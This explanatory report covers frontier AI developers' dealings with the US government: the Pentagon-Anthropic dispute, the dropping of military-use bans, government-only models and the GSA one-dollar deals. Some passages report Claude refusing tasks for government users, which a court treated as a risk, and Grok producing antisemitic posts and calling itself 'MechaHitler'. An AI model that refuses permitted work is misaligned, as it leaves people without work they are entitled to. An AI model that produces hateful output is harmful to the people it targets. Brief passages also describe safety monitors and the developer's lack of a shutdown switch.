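# How Frontier AI Developers Respond to Security and Political Demands from Their Own Governments

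## What can a government demand from an AI developer at home?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable AI models or ones close to them. In the United States they include OpenAI, Google, Elon Musk's xAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Developers commonly publish rules on what customers may do with their models, and some of those rules cover things governments want to do, such as gathering intelligence and fighting wars.

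US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass domestic surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which pick and strike targets with no person making the decision. In March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products endanger national security systems. The two sides went to court, so an unusual amount of information about their dealings is now public. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out much of it and is the source of many examples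 below.

### Where a developer can set a limit

A developer's limits on how its models are used are most visible in its usage policy, the written rules for customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers people using its apps, businesses building on Claude, and customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and resellers. Anthropic can rewrite the policy without asking anyone, so it can easily add or remove a limit that exists only there.

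A contract binds a particular customer, and neither side can change it alone. It can be looser than the developer's public usage policy. By January 2026, the terms for Anthropic's Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. A contract may also involve an intermediary. According to Scientific American, Claude entered classified systems in late 2024 on a platform run by Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. In that arrangement, commitments about how Claude is used are made through a third company.

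Safeguards are the technical limits. Developers build some into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, such as filters that score each request or answer and block the bad ones.

Safeguards appeal to developers because, unlike written limits, they work even if the customer breaks its word. A government may object to them more for the same reason. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, counted the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude among the reasons the Pentagon could treat the product as a risk, because Claude had refused tasks for government users before and might do so again. The District Court for the Northern District of California gave less weight to the one such incident it discussed, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because that agency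 had been using the ordinary commercial Claude and not the government version. Still, the appeals court's concern has some merit, since a military customer has to plan for the possibility that the model will refuse a task.

### Where the model runs

The same limit can be strong or nearly empty depending on whose computers the model is on.

A developer that runs its model as a cloud service can filter requests, update the filters and cut a customer off, because requests pass through systems it controls. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the company's Pentagon deal as a cloud-only deployment, with safeguards that OpenAI runs and updates and security-cleared OpenAI staff "in the loop". This is the company's own account, and Brianna Rosen, who directs Oxford's programme for cyber and technology policy, pointed out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects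 governance failures* that the public had not seen the full contract.

Anthropic's position on the Pentagon's classified networks was much weaker. It gave the Pentagon or a contractor a model called Claude Gov, but it cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitor on the system gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon then test before anyone uses it. Anthropic told the appeals court in April 2026 that it had no "kill switch", as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). So Anthropic could enforce its two limits there only through the contract. OpenAI's deal also covers classified work, which suggests that a developer's control depends heavily on who operates the system and not on secrecy alone.

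A third form puts the model on a device in the field, such as a vehicle or drone, where it can work without any connection to the developer. OpenAI ruled this out, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That may well be right, but the restriction does less to limit the uses Rosen describes as already under way in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, where AI helps generate targets and advises the people who decide. Those uses don't obviously require a model on the device.

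Finally, a developer can hand over the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Whoever holds them can run the model anywhere, without the filters, and retrain it to refuse less. The developer then has little control beyond the licence agreement.

### The government's levers

A government that dislikes a developer's limits has several ways to push. In rough order of force:

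1. Choosing another supplier: the government takes its money to a competitor, as any customer may.
2. Contract terms: it makes a clause the price of doing business, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did in January 2026 when he ordered "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts.
3. Informal threats: officials warn of penalties that they have not imposed and may never need to.
4. Exclusion from the supply chain: the government finds that a product endangers national security systems and keeps it out of them, including out of contractors' work on them.
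5. Export controls: it restricts which foreign customers or foreign nationals may have a technology, which reaches the developer's private business too, as Anthropic found in June 2026.
6. The Defense Production Act: it orders a company to accept government work and put it first, with criminal penalties for refusing.

A government can impose a harsher measure without first trying milder ones. Rosen notes that the Pentagon could have ended Anthropic's contract or reopened it to competition, but excluded the company instead.

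Nobody is sure how far the Defense Production Act goes. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War. The original version let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The strongest part still in force is Title I. It lets the president require companies to fill government orders before others, which is routine. It also lets him make a company accept a contract, and allocate goods and services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. Those last two powers are largely untested.

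In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two demands the government could make of an AI developer under Title I of the Act. In one, the government wants the same model without the contractual limits. It can argue that this is an existing product on new terms. The developer can answer that it sells no such product to anyone, and the regulations do by default let a company reject orders for things it doesn't supply. Rozenshtein thinks the government has a slightly stronger case here because the allocation power is so broad.

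The government might instead order the developer to retrain the model so that it stops refusing, which looks much more like demanding a new product. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One magistrate judge refused, ruling that Congress had never granted such a power. The government would have stronger legal footing under the Defense Production Act, which is less vague than the law the FBI relied on. But it would also face a free speech question, because no court has settled whether training a model is a form of expression. If it is, the order would force a company to express values it rejects.

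*The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that before using Title I the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. Scarcity would have been awkward to claim in Anthropic's case, since Hegseth had told the company that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026 would limit the priority power to declared emergencies.

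Most of the Act's powers were also set to expire on 30 September 2026. Eight days after that date, the Department of Energy, in *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), publicised plans to spend up to $150 million under Title III, the part of the Act that pays for industrial capacity. So at least the funding powers were still in use, but that doesn't settle whether the power to compel was.

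A threat to use the Act can work anyway. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would exclude it as a security risk, or might instead invoke the Act to compel its service on the grounds that it was essential to national security. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations told Justin Hendrix in *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026) that the pairing was incoherent. The threats did imply contradictory views of Anthropic's product, but they made more sense as bargaining, because the company could avoid both by accepting the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein similarly argues that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change what the company did.

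### Why the home government is different

A developer can usually refuse a foreign government's demands if it accepts losing revenue. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Leaving its home country would require a developer to move its researchers and data centres, and export controls might stop it from taking its technology. Its executives and staff also live within reach of the home government's courts and prosecutors. When President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, he also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the phase-out.

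The home government is also the company's customer, controls its access to classified work, and regulates its industry. Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and civilian agencies including the Treasury and the State Department began dropping Claude within days of Trump's order. Anthropic needed 18 months of vetting to get the security clearance for classified work. While the Pentagon was negotiating price and terms with Anthropic, it also had the power to label the company a security risk, which an ordinary customer does not have.

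American law limits what the government can do to a developer. The First Amendment forbids the government to punish a company for its opinions. The Fifth requires due process, which generally means notice and a chance to answer before the government takes something away. Agencies can use only the powers that Congress gave them, and a company can sue. These protections are incomplete. The California court ruled in August 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, but a month later a divided D.C. Circuit upheld an exclusion under a different statute. The appeals court reasoned that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views. If that reasoning stands, the Constitution gives a developer more protection for what it says about AI policy than for the terms on which it will sell.

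In China, a company generally needs to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it can offer a chatbot to the public, which makes many of the state's demands conditions of doing business. The Communist Party stands above both the regulator and the courts, so a developer has no realistic prospect of escaping those demands by suing. Rosen reports that Chinese state-affiliated commentators took the Anthropic dispute as proof that their country's fusion of military and civilian industry works better. That system does produce fewer public disputes, but this is weak evidence about what Chinese developers would do if they had a choice.

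### Four responses and three tests

A developer facing a demand can refuse, negotiate, comply openly, or comply quietly or in advance, and real cases mix these responses. Anthropic refused on two points, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that it could not "in good conscience" agree. But it had already conceded most of its other restrictions, and it was still exchanging draft language with the Pentagon on 4 March, after the designation. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" along with some listed limits, then reopened negotiations within days and obtained more explicit wording on domestic surveillance.

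A developer complies openly when it announces what it has changed. Scientific American reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to loosen safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems. If customers learn of such a change only from journalists, the developer has complied more quietly.

Complying in advance is the hardest response to detect, because it may leave no record. A developer might see what happened to a competitor and never write the same limit. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warned that blacklisting Anthropic would show many other companies what the government was willing to do. Hegseth told Anthropic that his other vendors had never raised its concerns. An outsider can't tell whether those vendors didn't share the concerns or had judged it wiser to keep quiet.

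To judge whether a commitment held, it helps to ask three separate things.

Whether the demand changed the text is the easiest question to answer when the document is public, because readers can compare the wording before and after. The comparison has to cover the whole document, since a new exception elsewhere can leave an unchanged clause with no effect.

For military work, it is often impossible to tell whether practice matched the written terms. Anthropic's two limits stayed in its Pentagon terms throughout, but the company cannot directly see whether the Pentagon kept to them. Duffy doubted that Anthropic could monitor for mass surveillance even among its commercial customers, since Claude might be built into a data broker's product or a network of licence plate readers.

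Keeping its limit plainly hurt Anthropic. Such harm is good evidence that a company meant what it wrote, though it doesn't show that the limit restrained anyone. The absence of harm is harder to interpret. OpenAI says the Pentagon already regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it. If so, neither side gave up anything by agreeing to a ban.

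## Why did AI developers drop their bans on military use?

American developers had loosened most of their limits on military work before the Pentagon threatened any of them. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI and Google deleted bans, while Anthropic and Meta publicly kept theirs but made exceptions for US agencies. No public record shows an official demanding any of these changes. The companies wanted government work, or at least the government's goodwill, and the reasons they gave changed over time.

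### Google's pledge of 2018

The best-known ban, Google's, began as a concession to employees. Google was a contractor on Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage using machine learning. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the project in April 2018 and that dozens resigned the next month. Google decided not to renew the contract, which was worth around $9 million, and Palantir took over the work.

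On 7 June 2018 Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons, other technologies meant mainly to injure people or "directly facilitate" their injury, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

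Google never promised to stay out of military work, and its pledge may not have excluded Maven. Google could have argued that the software's main purpose was to sort footage, but a critic could have answered that sorting footage "directly facilitates" injury if analysts use the results to choose targets. The pressure on Google in 2018 came from its staff, and it pushed the company away from the Pentagon.

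### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version dropped "military and warfare" and banned using the service "to harm yourself or others", with "develop or use weapons" as its example. OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* reported that the change was part of a larger rewrite, which OpenAI said was meant to make the policy clearer and more readable.

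OpenAI soon gave a better explanation than readability, which doesn't account for dropping a phrase as clear as "military and warfare". Spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said at Davos that many people had thought the "blanket prohibition on military" ruled out uses that OpenAI wanted to see, according to NBC San Diego.

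OpenAI said it still prohibited anyone, including the military, from using its tools to develop weapons, injure people, destroy property or conduct communications surveillance. But Felix would not say whether the rule against harm covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the new wording left OpenAI room to support military operations as long as it wasn't developing weapons in a narrow sense. Heidy Khlaaf of the security firm Trail of Bits objected that the emphasis had moved from safety to legality, when much of warfare is legal. Her objection looks stronger in hindsight, because the Pentagon later asked for "any lawful use".

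The Pentagon was interested in the technology at the time, but there is no sign that it was forcing OpenAI to drop the ban. Two months earlier, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had said that most available AI tools "aren't yet technically mature enough to comply with our ethical AI principles". The ban may not have restrained military use much. In 2023 OpenAI was unwilling to say whether it would enforce the ban, and The Intercept found signs that military staff were already using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork.

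### Anthropic writes exceptions

Anthropic had no general ban on military customers to drop. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited designing or using weapons and listed "battlefield management applications" among the forbidden kinds of tracking. In June 2024 Anthropic kept both prohibitions but added a clause that let it sign contracts with government customers on different terms if it judged the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate.

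Anthropic's early exceptions allowed selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were fighting human trafficking, identifying covert influence campaigns and warning of possible military activity in time for diplomacy. Anthropic kept its bans on weapons, disinformation campaigns, censorship and malicious cyber operations, and it limited the exceptions to models below a certain level on its risk scale. It said it made the exceptions because public servants had particular needs and legal powers. It did not mention a government request, although it may well have discussed those needs with agencies beforehand.

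On 7 November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude within Palantir's data platform. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reported that the platform was accredited at Impact Level 6, a Pentagon standard for systems that hold secret information. The companies said Claude would process data, speed up document review and help officials make urgent decisions "while preserving their decision-making authorities". In late 2024 the Pentagon also began building Claude into Maven, the project that Google had left.

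Very little of this shows in Anthropic's public bans. The version of the policy that took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, still forbids battlefield management, and Anthropic has added an explicit ban on software for targeting and fire control. But the policy also keeps its clause on government contracts, and readers could not have learned from the public list of prohibited uses that the company's Pentagon terms allowed offensive cyber operations.

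### Meta exempts its own government

Meta lets anyone download the weights of its Llama models, on terms that forbid use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Nick Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that US agencies and contractors could still use Llama for defence and national security. He named 14 partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and the weapons company Anduril. Another, Scale AI, was adapting Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

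Clegg did not name any military use that remained off limits to these partners. He wrote that countries using AI for national security were responsible for using it ethically and in line with international law, which left it largely to the government to decide what was acceptable. The ban still applied to everyone else, and Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) repeats it almost word for word.

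Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used an old Llama model to build a chatbot for intelligence work. The story, which Dawn ran as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), quoted Meta calling this use unauthorised and noted that the company had few ways to enforce its terms. Gizmodo's *Meta Wants You to Know It Really Loves America* suggested that the Reuters story might explain Meta's sudden change. It may explain the timing, but probably not the decision itself, since Meta could hardly have lined up 14 partners in a few days.

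Fortune (2024) read Clegg's post mainly as an argument for Meta's version of open-source AI. That reading fits the circumstances better, because policymakers in Washington were debating whether companies should release powerful models publicly, and Meta had good reason to show them that its releases helped the United States. This is about as close as any of the 2024 changes came to government pressure, but there is no known request for Meta to lift the ban.

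### OpenAI works with a weapons maker

On 4 December 2024 OpenAI and Anduril announced a partnership to improve defences against drones. They planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats so the models could quickly summarise information for the defences' operators. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called the partnership OpenAI's most significant push yet into defence. Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* (2024) reported that the companies did not disclose the financial terms.

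OpenAI still banned the use of its models to develop or use weapons. Whether its partnership with Anduril complied depends on what counts as part of a weapon. A model that helps an operator assess an incoming drone doesn't fire anything, but it may be part of a system that does. The announcement, reprinted in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), focused on threats from unmanned aircraft but also mentioned "legacy manned platforms". Suchman had expected the new wording to permit this kind of work, and OpenAI did not have to edit its policy again to do it.

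The two companies justified the partnership partly by citing the race with China. They wrote that if the United States "cedes ground", it risks losing the technological edge on which its security depends. They did not mention any government demand.

### Google withdraws its list

In February 2025 Google's *Responsible AI* replaced the company's 2018 principles with broad commitments to innovate boldly, develop AI responsibly and collaborate. It dropped the list of forbidden applications and did not mention weapons or surveillance. Google said that its work would stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and that it would assess whether the benefits of a project "substantially outweigh potential risks". The 2018 principles had set a similar test for harmful technologies in general but ruled out weapons entirely, whereas from 2025 Google could apply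 the test to weapons as well.

Google gave several reasons: AI had become a general-purpose technology, governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks, and democracies should lead in a "global competition". The first reason is partly persuasive, since a company that sells a widely available model can't easily control every use of it. But the 2018 pledge was about what Google itself would "design or deploy", and a company can sell general-purpose software and still promise not to design weapons.

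Trump returned to office in January 2025, so this is the only one of these policy changes his administration could have influenced from office. Google did not describe any request from officials. In a later report, Google (2026) said only that the update reflected its latest understanding of the technology's opportunities and risks.

### The agreements of 2025

By July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic said its agreement ran for two years and involved building prototypes trained further on Pentagon data. It told the public that its "strict usage policies" made Claude well suited to the work. The Pentagon said the purpose of OpenAI's agreement was to find uses for AI in both military and internal operations, and Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* gives purchasing and healthcare as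 examples.

Signing such an agreement would have openly contradicted OpenAI's 2023 policy. There is no evidence that the Pentagon asked any of the four companies to repeal a public ban as a condition of the award. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" came later and shaped the classified contracts of 2026.

### Which explanations fit?

Government pressure does not fit the timing well. The changes of 2024 all took place under President Biden, more than a year before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. The companies also say they sought the work. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that Anthropic had "worked proactively" to supply the military and intelligence agencies. He was defending the company against the Pentagon and had reason to stress its patriotism, but Anthropic's announcements from 2024 support his account.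 Officials may have made private requests that never became public, but nothing suggests that they threatened anyone.

There is more evidence for revenue as a motive. In October, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had hired Palantir's former security chief and appeared to be moving towards military contracts. Quartz noted that OpenAI had also put Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, on its board and hired a former Pentagon official to lead its national security policy team.

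The sums were fairly small, though. Anthropic's agreement came to at most $100 million a year, less than the revenue it says it gave up by cutting off firms with Chinese Communist Party links. If money was the motive, the developers were probably thinking of larger contracts later. They had examples to follow in Palantir and Anduril. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* found that the two companies had increased their share of defence revenue faster than most comparable contractors.

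Competition helps explain why the announcements clustered in late 2024. Meta and Anthropic made theirs within days of each other, and OpenAI followed a month later. Axios described a "public sector AI gold rush" in which companies that already understood government contracting had an advantage. Once one capable developer was willing to sell to the military, a competitor's ban no longer kept AI out of war and mostly lost it business. Competition can't explain why OpenAI deleted its ban in the first place, and the announcements could also have had a common cause.

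Fear of China appears late in the companies' explanations. Neither OpenAI in January 2024 nor Anthropic, when it announced its exceptions, gave it as a reason. Meta cited China in November, OpenAI and Anduril did so in December, and Google wrote of global competition in February. The companies may have held the concern privately all along, but it was also a convenient argument, especially for Meta, which used China's spending on AI both to defend open models and to dismiss the Chinese military's use of one.

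A change of conviction is the hardest explanation to test, partly because it isn't clear that executives ever believed in the bans. In *The Supply Side*, the Substack writer matt728243 quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling the New Yorker in 2016 that there were "some things we will never do with the Department of Defense", which implies there were others OpenAI would do. Google made its pledge during a staff revolt. Employees of its DeepMind laboratory signed another letter against military work in 2024, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) mentions, but Google removed the pledge within months. Its leaders may have done so less because they had changed their minds than because they no longer needed to satisfy their staff.

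Revenue and competition are therefore the best-supported explanations, and China became a more prominent reason over time. Since the companies acted voluntarily, these episodes are weak evidence of how they would behave under threat. Anthropic, for example, was among the first to make exceptions for intelligence agencies, yet it was the company that refused Hegseth. But the changes did show that a developer could reverse a published ban in a day, without notice or penalty. They also left the Pentagon with fewer restrictions to contest when it began making demands.

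## What do government-only models and one-dollar deals give each side?

By 2025 the main American developers were competing for government work. They offered special versions of their models to agencies that handle secret or sensitive material and sold more ordinary versions across the federal government for a dollar a year or less.

### How government versions differ

A developer may change the model itself for government customers, but more often it sells the public model in a form that meets federal security rules.

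Claude Gov is the clearest case of a model changed for government use. Anthropic built it using feedback from national security customers, and only people who work in classified environments can use it. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cited a person familiar with the product as saying it could run on top secret systems. Anthropic says Claude Gov is better than its other models at understanding intelligence and defence documents, at languages that matter to national security, and at interpreting cybersecurity data. It also says the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

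Caution about documents marked secret makes sense for a public chatbot, because most people who might paste one in shouldn't have it. That reason doesn't apply to users with security clearances, so Anthropic may have given up very little protection. Anthropic said Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but its announcement did not list the requests that Claude Gov accepts and the public Claude refuses. Still, Anthropic had loosened a safeguard for government customers about eight months before Hegseth's ultimatum.

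ChatGPT Gov differed mainly in where it ran. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025), an agency could host it in its own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud, which made it easier to meet the agency's security and privacy rules. It offered GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, and many of the features of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses. OpenAI's normal usage policies still applied, though the company was probably less able to notice violations than on its own service. OpenAI was also considering a version for Azure's classified regions.

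Gemini for Government is a Google bundle that combines Gemini models with search, image and video generation, the research tool NotebookLM, and agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Google's cloud has FedRAMP High authorisation, the government's highest level of security approval for cloud services that handle unclassified data. Google did not advertise any difference in what the models would refuse.

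For its government range, xAI (2025) offered its publicly available Grok models, custom models for national security and scientific customers, and engineers with security clearances. It promised that its models would "soon" be available in classified environments. It didn't explain how the custom models would behave differently from the public ones.

Of the four, only Anthropic advertised fewer refusals. But these were all sales announcements, and the other three may have made similar changes without mentioning them.

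### GenAI.mil

In December 2025 Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. It started with Gemini, and the Pentagon later added ChatGPT and Grok.

xAI's *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025) gives the supplier's account of Grok's place there. The platform would open Grok to 3 million military and civilian staff at Impact Level 5, a Pentagon security standard for sensitive unclassified information. Staff would also get live information from X, Musk's social network. For classified operations, xAI planned a separate family of "government-optimized" models.

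The 3 million figure is the number of people who could use Grok, and actual use may be much lower. Putting several developers' models on one platform strengthens the Pentagon's bargaining position, since it can move staff between models without building a new system.

### The OneGov deals

The General Services Administration (GSA) handles much of the federal government's shared purchasing. Through its OneGov programme, it negotiates government-wide prices directly with technology companies. FedScoop reported that in August 2025 the GSA added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of products with pre-negotiated terms.

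The near-free offers began the next day, when GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 and urged other American AI companies to follow. Anthropic matched the price within a week, and GSA offered Claude to Congress and the courts as well. Google went down to $0.47, in a deal that GSA presented as giving agencies more options. In September, GSA described xAI's $0.42 offer as its cheapest and longest so far.

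| Developer | Price per agency | First term | What agencies got | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 | One year | ChatGPT Enterprise and training, plus 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models | 50% off usage charges from October 2026 to the end of 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | Up to one year | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government, with technical support | An extension to 31 October 2026, then 40% off usage charges |
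| Google | $0.47 | One year, on an offer announced as valid through 2026 | Gemini for Government | Two extensions, the second to 28 February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 | 18 months, to March 2027 | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, with engineers to help set them up | First term still running |

Claude for Government handles sensitive but unclassified work and is a different product from Claude Gov. The xAI deal covered the standard Grok models and gave agencies an "upgrade path" to subscriptions that had higher usage limits and were designed to meet federal and Pentagon security standards.

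The first deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were due to expire on 30 September 2026. GSA replaced OpenAI's flat fee with a charge per token, the small chunk of text that models read and write. Anthropic first got an extra month, according to Will (2026) in FedScoop's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*. It then moved to token charges too, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Will gives Anthropic's old price as $1 per user, but GSA originally announced it as $1 per agency.

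Google kept its flat price. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reported that the deal lapsed on a Sunday in November and that an update to GSA's website extended it two days later. GSA itself began charging for USAi, its platform for trying out different companies' models, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026).

### What an agency of 50,000 saves

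Suppose an agency gives all 50,000 of its staff ChatGPT Enterprise. Before the OneGov deal, the price on GSA's schedule was $191 per user per year, a GSA spokesperson said in Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. The agency would have paid:

50,000 × $191 = $9.55 million a year

Under OneGov it paid $1, a discount of about 99.99999%.

Private companies probably paid more. Maginative's *OpenAI Is Offering ChatGPT Enterprise to the Entire Federal Government for $1* put the usual price at around $60 per user per month, or $36 million a year for 50,000 people. The $191 figure is safer to use because it comes from a government contract and OpenAI's business prices vary by customer.

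Even $9.55 million probably overstates the saving, since few agencies would have bought every employee a seat at full price. If this agency would have bought 10,000 seats, it saved $1.91 million. The same problem affects GSA's claim that its AI deals have saved about $1.4 billion while expanding access for roughly 3.5 million employees. That is about $400 per employee, but it counts as a saving only to the extent that agencies would otherwise have spent the money.

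Token charges greatly change the total. If the 50,000 staff each used an average of $10 worth of tokens a month at list prices, the agency would owe $3 million a year after OpenAI's 50% discount. The $10 is an assumption, and agencies may struggle to make a better estimate. Wilkinson cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that such costs are hard to predict because suppliers don't make clear how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another research firm, warned that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the bill.

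### A foothold for one side, a habit for the other

GSA says it made the cheap deals because agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase. This was a real benefit to agencies, since one that found a chatbot useless lost only a dollar.

The developers wanted later sales. Constellation Research's *Anthropic matches OpenAI $1 deal for US government* (2025) interpreted the offers by OpenAI and Anthropic as a bet that nearly free access would lead to profitable contracts. The move to token charges fits that interpretation but doesn't yet show that the bet paid off, because the new prices have applied only since October 2026.

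Agencies may also find it hard to leave once staff have built their work around a product. Shortly before the xAI deal, GSA officials said they were trying to extend the short agreements so that agencies wouldn't "see OEM creep within their infrastructure", MeriTalk reported. OEM, or original equipment manufacturer, here means the AI company. A longer deal delays the price rise, but it also gives staff more time to become attached to the product. Having several suppliers is better protection, because an agency with access to four similar products can threaten to switch. Even so, Wilkinson described agencies in October 2026 as contending with "dependency on promotional pricing".

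Selling a product worth millions for $1 also looks a lot like giving a gift, and these companies had a stake in the government's decisions on regulation, export controls and data centres. Musk thanked Trump by name in GSA's announcement of the xAI deal, and Altman presented OpenAI's deal as "delivering on President Trump's AI Action Plan". GSA announced the main terms publicly and offered every eligible agency the same price, which leaves little room for favours to particular officials. But a developer could still hope for goodwill from the administration, and nobody can easily check whether it got any.

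The prices were also hard on smaller competitors, because a company that needs to charge for each seat can't match a price of one dollar for a whole agency. GSA's invitation to other American developers is a reasonable answer to this complaint from Google or xAI, which could afford to accept it, but it doesn't help a start-up much. Discounts of 40% or 50% are easier to compete with, so the problem may shrink as the flat fees end.

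The loudest objections to the xAI deal concerned Grok's output more than its price, because Grok had made antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". More than 30 advocacy groups asked the White House budget office to keep Grok out of federal systems, and several Democratic lawmakers questioned GSA, according to Fortune (2025). xAI said it was removing the posts and promised tighter safeguards, and GSA went ahead with the deal.

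The foothold also exposes developers to political demands. OpenAI's new agreement includes GSA's terms for AI products, and GSA has been drafting a stricter clause. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to parts of the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles", as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. A developer can refuse such terms, but if GSA insists on them, the developer could lose the easiest way to reach almost every federal agency at once.

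### Anthropic's removal from the catalogue

GSA closed that route to Anthropic on 27 February 2026, the same day Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology because of its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and weapons. GSA announced that it was removing Anthropic from USAi and the Multiple Award Schedule, and its administrator, Edward Forst, said it would work with AI companies "who fit the bill". According to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump directs government to 'immediately cease' using Anthropic technology* (2026), GSA also terminated the OneGov deal for all three branches of government, so Congress and the courts lost a cheap office tool too.

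Removing Claude from agencies' work was slower. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers. Anthropic had said in 2025 that the laboratory's work with Claude would include research on nuclear deterrence. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had just used Claude to help plan a drive on Mars. At the Office of Personnel Management, Claude was still in a pilot phase. FedScoop expected the disruption to continue as agencies removed Claude from their work.

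Agencies depended on Anthropic where they had built Claude into research or software and would have to rebuild and test that work with another model. They did not depend on it for a general chatbot, since they could get ChatGPT or Gemini for a dollar or less. Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump's directive* (2026) reported that Trump's order allowed six months for the phase-out, which suggests that the administration expected the switch to take time.

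Anthropic lost almost no revenue when GSA removed it from OneGov, because each agency paid only $1 under the deal, but it lost the chance at the paid contracts the deal was supposed to lead to. It had no commercial way to force GSA to take it back, and it returned through the courts. After a federal judge in California temporarily blocked Trump's order on 26 March, GSA withdrew the removal and restored Anthropic's earlier status.

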